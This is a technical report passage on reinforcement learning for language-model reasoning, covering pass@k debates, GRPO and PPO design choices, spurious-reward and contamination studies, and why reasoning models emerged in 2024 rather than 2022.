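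Moonshot gave a different reason from DeepSeek's for leaving out a value network. It hypothesized that a value network would discourage mistakes the model could learn from. An accurate value network would rate a step containing an error lower than one leading directly to the answer, so training would discourage the mistaken step. But a model that makes the mistake, notices it and still gets the right answer has practised the recovery that long reasoning requires. Rewarding the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including the recovery. Moonshot did not test this hypothesis separately.

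Moonshot considered length the most important thing to scale. It trained with a context of up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy kept improving as the limit rose. Moonshot reasoned that a long chain of thought can do what a search program does. Responses of this length are slow to generate, and one could hold up all the others. Moonshot therefore used what it called partial rollouts, in which the system saved any response that exceeded a set number of tokens and continued it in the next round.

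The team also saw responses grow longer than they needed to be, and added a length reward. Within the group of responses to one question, it calculated

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct response receives λ. A wrong response receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise. If the shortest response has 2,000 tokens and the longest 10,000, a correct response gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong one gets 0 at 3,000 tokens and −0.375 at 9,000, so the model gets no bonus for a short wrong answer. Moonshot multiplied this length reward by a weight and added it to the main reward. It left the length reward out at the start of training because including it slowed early learning, which suggests that the model first needed to write at length without being penalized.

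Moonshot also compared its method with ReST, a form of expert iteration. Moonshot's method needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, which the team attributed to penalizing wrong answers.

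## 2025 to 2026: Does the training add ability or draw out what was there?

R1-Zero's accuracy rose about fivefold during training, and researchers have argued ever since about where the improvement came from. Some think the base model could already solve these problems but seldom did, and the reward only made it do so more often. Others think training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

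The two views predict different results for pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. If training only draws out existing ability, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one sample, but the base model should catch up when each gets hundreds. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead however large k is. DeepSeek saw a hint of the first pattern in 2024, when reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of DeepSeekMath's majority-vote answers but not its pass@k.

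### How accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and training changes the chance of a correct answer like this:

| Number of problems | Chance per answer, before | Chance per answer, after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 46% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% |

Pass@1, the average chance that a single answer is correct, rises from 9.8% to 27.6% after training. The chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^256, where p is the chance per answer. For the 60 easier problems, this is practically 100% both before and after training. For the next ten, it falls from 99% to 23%. Pass@256 therefore drops from 69.9% to 62.3%, even though pass@1 nearly triples. With 16 samples per problem, the two models are almost level, at 59.1% before training and 60.2% after.

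The ten rare successes can disappear because they rarely produce a training signal. If the model writes eight answers to a question it solves 2% of the time, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, and GRPO then gets no signal from them. Meanwhile, updates on other questions strengthen the model's usual methods, which may make it less likely to try the unusual one that this question needs.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%.

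To estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct, they used

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of five answers is correct, there are ten ways to pick two of them and six of those miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 40%.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also found it on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 samples.

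On the 2024 AIME, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. In part of the programming test, the trained model solved 20 problems, and Yue and colleagues list one of these that the base model did not solve.

One objection is that a model may eventually guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The team therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

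By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k the team tested. It was fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of R1, a stronger model, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts.

The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen that range. When the team compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, three left pass@256 on the 821 test problems very slightly above the base model's. Pass@256 fell clearly when they trained with GRPO for three times as long. That extra training raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on the test problems. This looks like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems, which a larger and more varied set might prevent.

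What it means for a base model to be "able" to solve a problem is also debatable. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning, had reported four AIME problems that it solved within 64 samples but its starting model did not. On their project page, Yue and colleagues answered that the starting model could solve all four, three within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. That supports their claim about what the model can produce. But a solution that appears once in thousands of attempts is not much different from no solution for anyone who has to use a single answer.

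### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

The pass@k studies concern which problems a model can solve. Other researchers looked for the self-correcting style itself in base models.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions. It already corrected itself in a fair number of responses. In one it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The team counted a question as showing self-reflection only if both a list of phrases and a second language model detected it in at least one of eight responses. They left "wait" off their list because it gave too many false positives, but DeepSeek had included it when measuring R1-Zero's reflection.

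R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but the reflection did not reliably help. For questions where R1-Zero sometimes reflected, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, and reflecting may have helped it find correct answers during training. But how often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of its reasoning ability.

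In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same training works on some models and not on others. They used Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, in the same way for 250 steps. Both models had similarly low scores at the start, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

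The team then looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. It began to improve around step 30, when its responses became much longer and it checked and backtracked more. Llama hardly developed these habits.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. When the examples were instead padded to the same length with meaningless filler, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so length alone was not enough. Even examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. Llama apparently needed to see how to search for a solution, and could then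 learn from the reward which searches succeeded.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. This fits the first view well, since an outcome reward can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some successful attempt.

### A flaw that makes wrong answers longer

Longer responses are the most visible sign of what R1-Zero learned, but a bias in the original GRPO formula can also make a model's responses longer. The formula penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Liu and colleagues pointed out that it also rewards each token more in a short correct answer than in a long one. A model trained this way learns to make its wrong answers longer than its correct ones.

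Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Responses grew longer under both methods while accuracy was rising. When progress slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which produced much shorter wrong answers and about the same accuracy. The team also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it.

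*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found the bias in GRPO. In its experiments, a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones.

Because of this flaw, growing length in a GRPO run doesn't by itself show that a model is learning to think for longer. But the flaw probably doesn't explain most of R1-Zero's growth. On the 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero. The flaw should have shortened correct responses, but they became eight times as long, partly because R1-Zero also solved harder problems. It is also unclear whether the flaw affected R1-Zero at all, because the formula DeepSeek published for the model in *Nature* doesn't divide by response length.

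### Random rewards and remembered problems

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a much stranger result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose anyway:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
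| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right answer format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards* traces it to the clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% in either direction, giving a range of 0.68 to 1.02. If random updates push the probability below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so on average the probability recovers. The upper limit never takes effect, because no probability can exceed 1. Over many updates, tokens the model already favours become more likely. For Qwen, that strengthened useful habits from pretraining, such as working through a problem in Python code.

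Others suspected that part of the gain was an illusion caused by a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that a trained model should at least beat the original model given an ordinary good prompt. The prompt matters a great deal for Qwen. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard chat template and gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B just the question, its accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 50.6% to 69.0% without any training, nearly as large a gain as random rewards had produced.

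A more serious possibility was that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. It had evidently memorized much of the older test, so training with a random reward might only help it recall the answers.

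To check this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of five or ten steps, with awkward numbers that no website would contain. An exact match was nearly impossible, so they gave partial credit for close answers. For example, an answer of 100.4 would earn about 0.8 if the right answer were 100. Rewarding accuracy improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

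Memorization may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can also help in settings without contamination. They checked that their training problems do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but this only partly addresses the concern, because Wu and colleagues audited the test problems. In support of memorization, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that such training acts through particular layers in Qwen to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

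Many small reproductions of R1-Zero trained Qwen and tested it on MATH. If either explanation is right, a large gain in such an experiment doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. The dispute has less bearing on R1-Zero itself, which started from a different base model.

### Evidence that training adds something

The replies to Yue and colleagues either question their measure or point to longer and broader training.

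Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought is also accurate and complete. A language model judged each chain several times, and the team checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

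They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on mathematics with answer checks. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which Qwen can't have seen in training. It was much less clear on two older tests, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and training brought no improvement on the physics-heavy test.

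The disagreement is partly due to who judged the reasoning. Yue and colleagues' readers examined only a few hard problems, and accepted at least one of the base model's solutions to most of them. Wen and colleagues' judge covered far more problems, but it was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. It may be more likely to accept a reasoning model's thorough solutions than a base model's terser ones, especially because incomplete reasoning counted as wrong.

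Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, and s the share of responses with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound: −s(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning becomes more common as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

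This partly answers the worry about lucky answers, like the one in DeepMind's face-mask problem, but it holds only on average, and progress can be slow. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The formula also can't settle the main dispute. If s is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce, so the theory describes how training makes good reasoning more common but not how a model first produces it.

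The other main reply is to train for longer. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model could really explore. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported gains in pass@k up to 1,024 samples, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The programming result is harder to dismiss because a guessed program is unlikely to pass tests of its behaviour.

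The new arithmetic problems provide a small controlled test of whether a model can learn to combine skills. Qwen was already good at single calculations but much worse at long sequences of them. After training with accurate rewards, it scored higher than the base model did when credited with the best of 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues concluded that training had extended its single-step skill to longer problems. Llama never passed the best-of-16 mark, even with accurate rewards. Sixteen attempts are few, however, and Qwen's base model might have caught up if given several hundred.

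The two views are also harder to tell apart when a problem requires combining skills the model already has. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time and a problem takes 50 steps. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so a sample of 1,024 answers would probably not include a correct one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Training drew out existing skills, since the model could already do each step, but in practice it also gave the model the ability to solve the problem.

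### Where the two sides agree

The argument continued in 2026. Wen and colleagues wrote in that year's version of their paper that the training can extend the "reasoning boundary" in both mathematics and programming. That June, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) answered Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum here means a chosen order for the training problems.

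The positions are closer than the titles suggest. Yue and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base, and they say that larger models and more data might change the result. They planned to compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero, which would test DeepSeek's claims much better than experiments on small Qwen models. Wen and colleagues reproduced the crossover in ordinary pass@k.

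Both groups also accept that training needs some success to start from. On their project page, Yue and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning might discover an answer with millions of samples if the base model finds it once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but almost certainly won't if the rate is one in 10 billion. The remaining dispute is over how far training can move that limit, for example by making easier skills reliable first, and whether a correct answer that is rare or badly reasoned should count as an ability.

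### In what sense nobody taught R1-Zero to reason at length

DeepSeek's account of its training data supports much of the first view. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include answers from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's web data, but that some pages contained a significant number of them, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Guo and colleagues also write that the large amount of mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They say this lets it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out and improves the good ones.

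Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, gives a similar description in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. He says that if a correct answer is among the model's 15 or so guesses, training makes it the most likely one.

Kambhampati also objects to calling the result reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded every token in a correct response, including tangents and dead ends, so he thinks it is strange to train only on outcomes and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". Wen and colleagues' formula partly answers this objection, since sound steps should become more likely on average if they lead to more right answers. But Liu and colleagues' finding that reflection often made no difference to accuracy supports his warning against taking R1-Zero's text at face value.

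DeepSeek did run one experiment to rule out the possibility that its models had simply copied o1. It applied the same kind of training, for about 10,000 updates, to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. Guo and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
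| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, after reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 column is more convincing because a model released in 2024 could not have been trained on those problems. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal without having seen o1's outputs.

The model may already have seen careful reasoning before this experiment, because text from 2024 and earlier includes many forum posts and worked solutions in which people notice their own mistakes, as well as some answers from older language models. DeepSeek also published no pass@k scores for the experiment, and compared the trained model with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version instead of the base model it started from. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the training added ability or drew it out. The method also didn't work on every small model. In DeepSeek's earlier attempts, models with 7 and 16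 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer.

The first half of claim (d), that long, self-correcting reasoning arises without anyone teaching it, is therefore true of the reinforcement learning but not of the whole training. The base model had already learned the steps, such as stopping, checking and starting again, from text written by people and other models. Reinforcement learning then made it use them far more often.

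Whether this happens depends on the base model. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on the same puzzles with the same reward, but Llama did not learn to backtrack until they showed it examples of backtracking.

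## Looking back: Why the effect appeared in 2024 and not in 2022

Once reasoning models had appeared, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, asked why nobody had built one sooner. If the method amounts to rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, a company could have tried it on GPT-3 in 2022 and built it into GPT-4. Ruthenis thought the idea had been obvious, and doubted that every laboratory had lacked the money or the attention. Ruthenis guessed that the obvious approach doesn't work without some odd, unpublished tricks.

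DeepSeek's recipe combines several ordinary ingredients that earlier experiments lacked. None of them is a trick of that kind, though some matter more than they appear to.

### Weak base models

DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which produced repetitive text and made no real gain on the AIME. Guo and colleagues report that models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters then made large gains, and advise anyone testing the method to start with a large model.

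Noam Brown made a similar argument on the Latent Space podcast. He said that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. But he also said that reasoning models "could have happened earlier", and he did not think better base models were the only reason for the timing. The podcast's notes include the hypothesis that o1 needed a GPT-4-class model to start from, but it is labelled "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it.

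Size can't be the whole explanation, because much smaller models learned from this kind of training in 2025. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Their final scores were:

| Parameters | 500 MATH problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 58.0% | 3.5% |
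| 7 billion | 81.4% | 17.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 48.1% |

The smallest model does learn something. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the same half-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH problems from 15.8% to 34.4%, but its AIME score stayed below 1%. DeepSeek tested mainly on the AIME during development, so it might have missed progress on easier problems, although the repetition was a real fault. DeepSeek later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, so 7 billion parameters can be enough if the model knows enough mathematics.

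At least one model of 2022 may have been good enough for answer-only training to work. GPT-3 was a poor candidate, since the best models of early 2021 solved only about 7% of MATH. Google's Minerva was a much better one. It often generated correct answers that lost the majority vote, so it could solve many problems some of the time, which is what answer-only training needs. No one seems to have published an attempt to train Minerva this way.

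### The text behind the base model

The best evidence on pretraining comes from *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tried to make Llama respond better to reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* used GRPO to train two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on the same 8,000 or so competition problems. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and its accuracy rose. Llama typically stated an answer at once, then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and it barely improved.

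The team then gave Llama some mid-training, which is further text prediction on selected material between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each trial used 20 billion tokens:

- After one refined collection of mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning brought large gains.
- After another collection of mathematical web pages, it brought only marginal gains, and the repetition remained.
- Adding long, self-correcting solutions to the better collection increased the gains, but training became unstable, with sudden jumps in length and drops in accuracy.

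A more detailed prompt reduced the jumps in length. Training became stable when the team also raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

In a longer trial, Llama scored about the same on ordinary tests after 70 billion tokens of mid-training as after 100 billion, but the second version gained more from reinforcement learning. Test scores therefore don't fully predict how much a base model will gain from reinforcement learning, and a researcher in 2022 could easily have picked the wrong model.

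After 220 billion tokens of mid-training, Llama roughly matched Qwen once both had been trained with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the training text causes much of the difference between models. It is weaker evidence about what was possible in 2022, because the most successful version was trained partly on reasoning produced by DeepSeek's models, and a 2024 Llama model had cleaned up most of the mathematical web text.

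SimpleRL-Zoo includes a useful comparison between two older models, each with 7 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues used the same training settings for both:

| Base model | GSM8K | 500 MATH problems | What happened to the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 2023 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | Longer ones turned into gibberish in mixed languages |
| DeepSeekMath, early 2024 | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | Grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens, with more checking |

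The MATH gain for DeepSeekMath is probably overstated. DeepSeek had measured 36.2% for this base model, so the low starting score may mostly reflect the prompt. The change in behaviour is harder to attribute to the prompt. Responses that checked a result or worked through a list of cases became three to four times as common. A model that existed more than six months before o1's release could therefore already learn to write longer responses and check its work from answer rewards alone. It was the same size as the Mistral model, but DeepSeek had trained it on far more mathematics than is usual for general-purpose models.

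Real pretraining data is too large and varied for anyone to know exactly what a model has seen. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore pretrained models with only 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic problems. They controlled the number of operations in each problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

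In one experiment, the pretraining problems had two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on unfamiliar problems by as much as 42%. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not produce such gains. Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to that setting when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or zero. At 1%, this worked even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

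Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

These results fit the idea that answer rewards can build on a few simple examples but can't replace them. But the 1% threshold comes from a tiny model in an artificial world, so we can't use it to estimate how much self-correction a web-trained model needs to have seen. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) raises a similar doubt about earlier mid-training research, some of which used only small datasets and narrow tasks.

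### Settings that suppress long answers

Some default settings in reinforcement learning work well for short responses but badly for long ones. One is λ, a number in PPO that controls how far credit for the final result travels back through a response.

PPO's value network predicts the final reward after every token. To judge a token, PPO adds up the changes in that prediction from that point on, giving less weight to later ones:

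A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Here A_t is the advantage of token t, and δ_t is the change in the prediction when the model writes that token. For the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the last prediction. If λ is 1, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before token t. If λ is 0.95, the reward's weight halves with about every 14 tokens of distance from the end, so it is 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000.

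The training signal for early tokens then depends on the value network's predictions. This would work if the predictions were accurate, but the value network usually learns from targets in which the influence of the final reward fades in the same way.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a related fault. Developers often start the value network as a copy of a reward model trained to score only finished responses. The copy gives low scores to unfinished text, so its predictions tend to rise as the response nears completion, however good the reasoning is. This rise gives early tokens the most undeserved credit, and the language model learns to write shorter answers.

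The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on the AIME. PPO with the usual settings scored 5.6%, while GRPO, which has no value network, scored 35.8%. PPO reached 41.9% when the team trained the value network in advance and set its λ to 1. The λ for updating the language model worked best slightly below 1, because this reduces noise. A λ of 0.95 or 0.99 gave about 41–42%, while a λ of 1 gave 29.4%.

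Two other teams saw a similar effect. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, but nearly matched it when λ was 1. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout and got stable training with otherwise ordinary PPO. They also found it important not to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01 after 5,000.

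The penalty for drifting from the starting model can also discourage long answers. In PPO, developers usually subtract a small amount from the reward at every token, depending on how far the model has drifted. If the average penalty is 0.0002 per token, a response of 500 tokens loses 0.1, while one of 5,000 tokens loses 1, the whole reward for a correct answer. GRPO applies its penalty separately from the reward. Guo and colleagues say only that PPO's version "may" limit length, but when Hu and colleagues tested the penalties on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing them gave the best accuracy and the most growth in length.

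Someone who got 5.6% with default PPO in 2022 might reasonably have given up on the idea. A reply to Ruthenis made the general point that in machine learning it is hard to tell a bad idea from a good one implemented with a small error.

But λ can't explain most of the disappointing results before 2024. STaR, DeepMind's experiments and ReST-EM used expert iteration, and DeepSeekMath used GRPO. Neither method has a λ. On Llama 2, PPO levelled off at about the same accuracy as expert iteration. The explanation applies mainly to PPO experiments such as *ReFT* (2024), whose formula includes both λ and a discount factor.

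Other features of the early experiments probably mattered more:

- **Short limits.** DeepSeek cut off responses at 1,024 tokens when it trained DeepSeekMath in 2024. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the same base model's responses grew to more than 1,200 tokens on average, so the old limit would have cut off many of them.
- **Imitation first.** ReFT and several other experiments began by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Zeng and colleagues found that starting with conventional examples of this kind limits exploration and leads to lower accuracy after reinforcement learning.
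- **Too little training.** Hu and colleagues saw their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy and response length rise faster from around step 680, after about 5.6 million responses. PPO on Llama 2 had levelled off after about 60,000. That run had stopped improving, however, so continuing it might not have helped.
- **Few or easy problems.** Training on the MATH problems alone soon reached a plateau for Hu and colleagues, while a larger and more varied set kept bringing gains.

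The difficulty of the problems is hard to separate from the strength of the model. A weak model needs easy problems, because it would almost never earn a reward on hard ones. But easy problems don't require long reasoning, so training on them does little to teach a weak model to reason at length.

Unreliable rewards explain less of the delay. Guo and colleagues stress that R1-Zero's success depended on an accurate reward, and the earlier DeepSeekMath used a learned reward model. But most of the other early experiments included a direct answer check and still produced only small gains.

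### Money and priorities

A large laboratory could have afforded the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate of about $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's own figure was lower. Leading companies were often spending tens of millions of dollars to pretrain a single model. The experiments probably cost more than the final run, because a team has to generate millions of responses to test one version of the method. Brown told Latent Space that these experiments became easier as models got faster and more capable.

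Brown's account also contradicts an assumption in Ruthenis's question. By late 2021, Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning as a route to reasoning. When the podcast's host asked why Sutskever's early attempt had failed, Brown replied that in many ways it had succeeded, and that later work built on it. But OpenAI put the vast majority of its resources into scaling up pretraining. Many of Brown's colleagues valued reinforcement learning mainly as a way to learn more from limited data, and even in late 2023 they disagreed about how much compute to commit in response to the new results.

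That leaves Google, which had Minerva, many researchers and far more compute than most. The host repeated David Luan's explanation for why Google had fallen behind in scaling language models, and Brown agreed with it. Luan, a former OpenAI executive, had said that Google's Brain laboratory divided its compute among so many researchers that nobody could pool enough for a large, risky project. The same arrangement would also have made a long, expensive reinforcement-learning run difficult.

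Researchers who did work on reasoning often tried approaches other than rewarding only correct answers. Epoch AI notes that methods such as Monte Carlo tree search had only modest success in improving reasoning before 2024.

### Ranking the explanations

1. Unsuitable pretraining has the strongest support. In OctoThinker, changing the text turned a model that barely responded into one that did, and the artificial arithmetic experiments show a similar dependence under tighter control.
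2. Restrictive experiments come next, especially short limits and starting with imitation. The DeepSeekMath base model learned to check its work in 2025 under conditions that DeepSeek had not tried on it in 2024. But several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.
3. Small models clearly limit performance on hard tests such as the AIME. They don't prevent all learning, and the largest models of 2022 were not small.
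4. The effect of λ is large and at least three teams found it, but few of the early experiments depended on it. The evidence on drift penalties is thinner.
5. Organisational priorities rest mostly on one OpenAI researcher's memories. They explain the timing at OpenAI better than the absence of results elsewhere.
6. Lack of money has the least support, at least for the largest companies.

The explanations also reinforce each other, because small gains gave laboratories little reason to pay for longer runs on harder problems, which might have produced larger gains.

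To find out whether the method, the data or the base model delayed the effect, researchers could train a large base model from 2022 with the methods of 2025, and a base model from 2024 with the methods of 2022. If the 2022 model learned to correct itself and improved on competition problems, the main obstacle would have been the method. If it did so only after mid-training on mathematical text written before 2022, the obstacle would have been the data, and researchers could have removed it at the time. If it failed even then, the method probably needed better base models. Training the 2024 model would show whether the limits and imitation stage of the 2022 methods were enough to hide the effect.

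SimpleRL-Zoo comes closest to the first half of this experiment, but its oldest model dates from 2023 and has only 7 billion parameters. Minerva would be the ideal subject, but Google never released it, so only Google could run the experiment on it.

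## 2025 to 2026: How far the method has scaled, and whether step rewards and search came back

OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1. The result was a much stronger model that also needed less of the hand-built solution selection OpenAI had added to o1 for programming contests.

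### o3 against o1 with hand-built selection

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, trained further on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi with hand-built selection | 2214 | 98% |
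| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

o1-ioi is the system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. To choose among its 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, it grouped those that gave identical outputs on 256 test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the best program from the top one. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads. On Codeforces, a much simpler rule brought most of the benefit. Rejecting programs that failed the contest's public tests raised the rating from 1807 to 2092, and the rest of the procedure added only 122 points.

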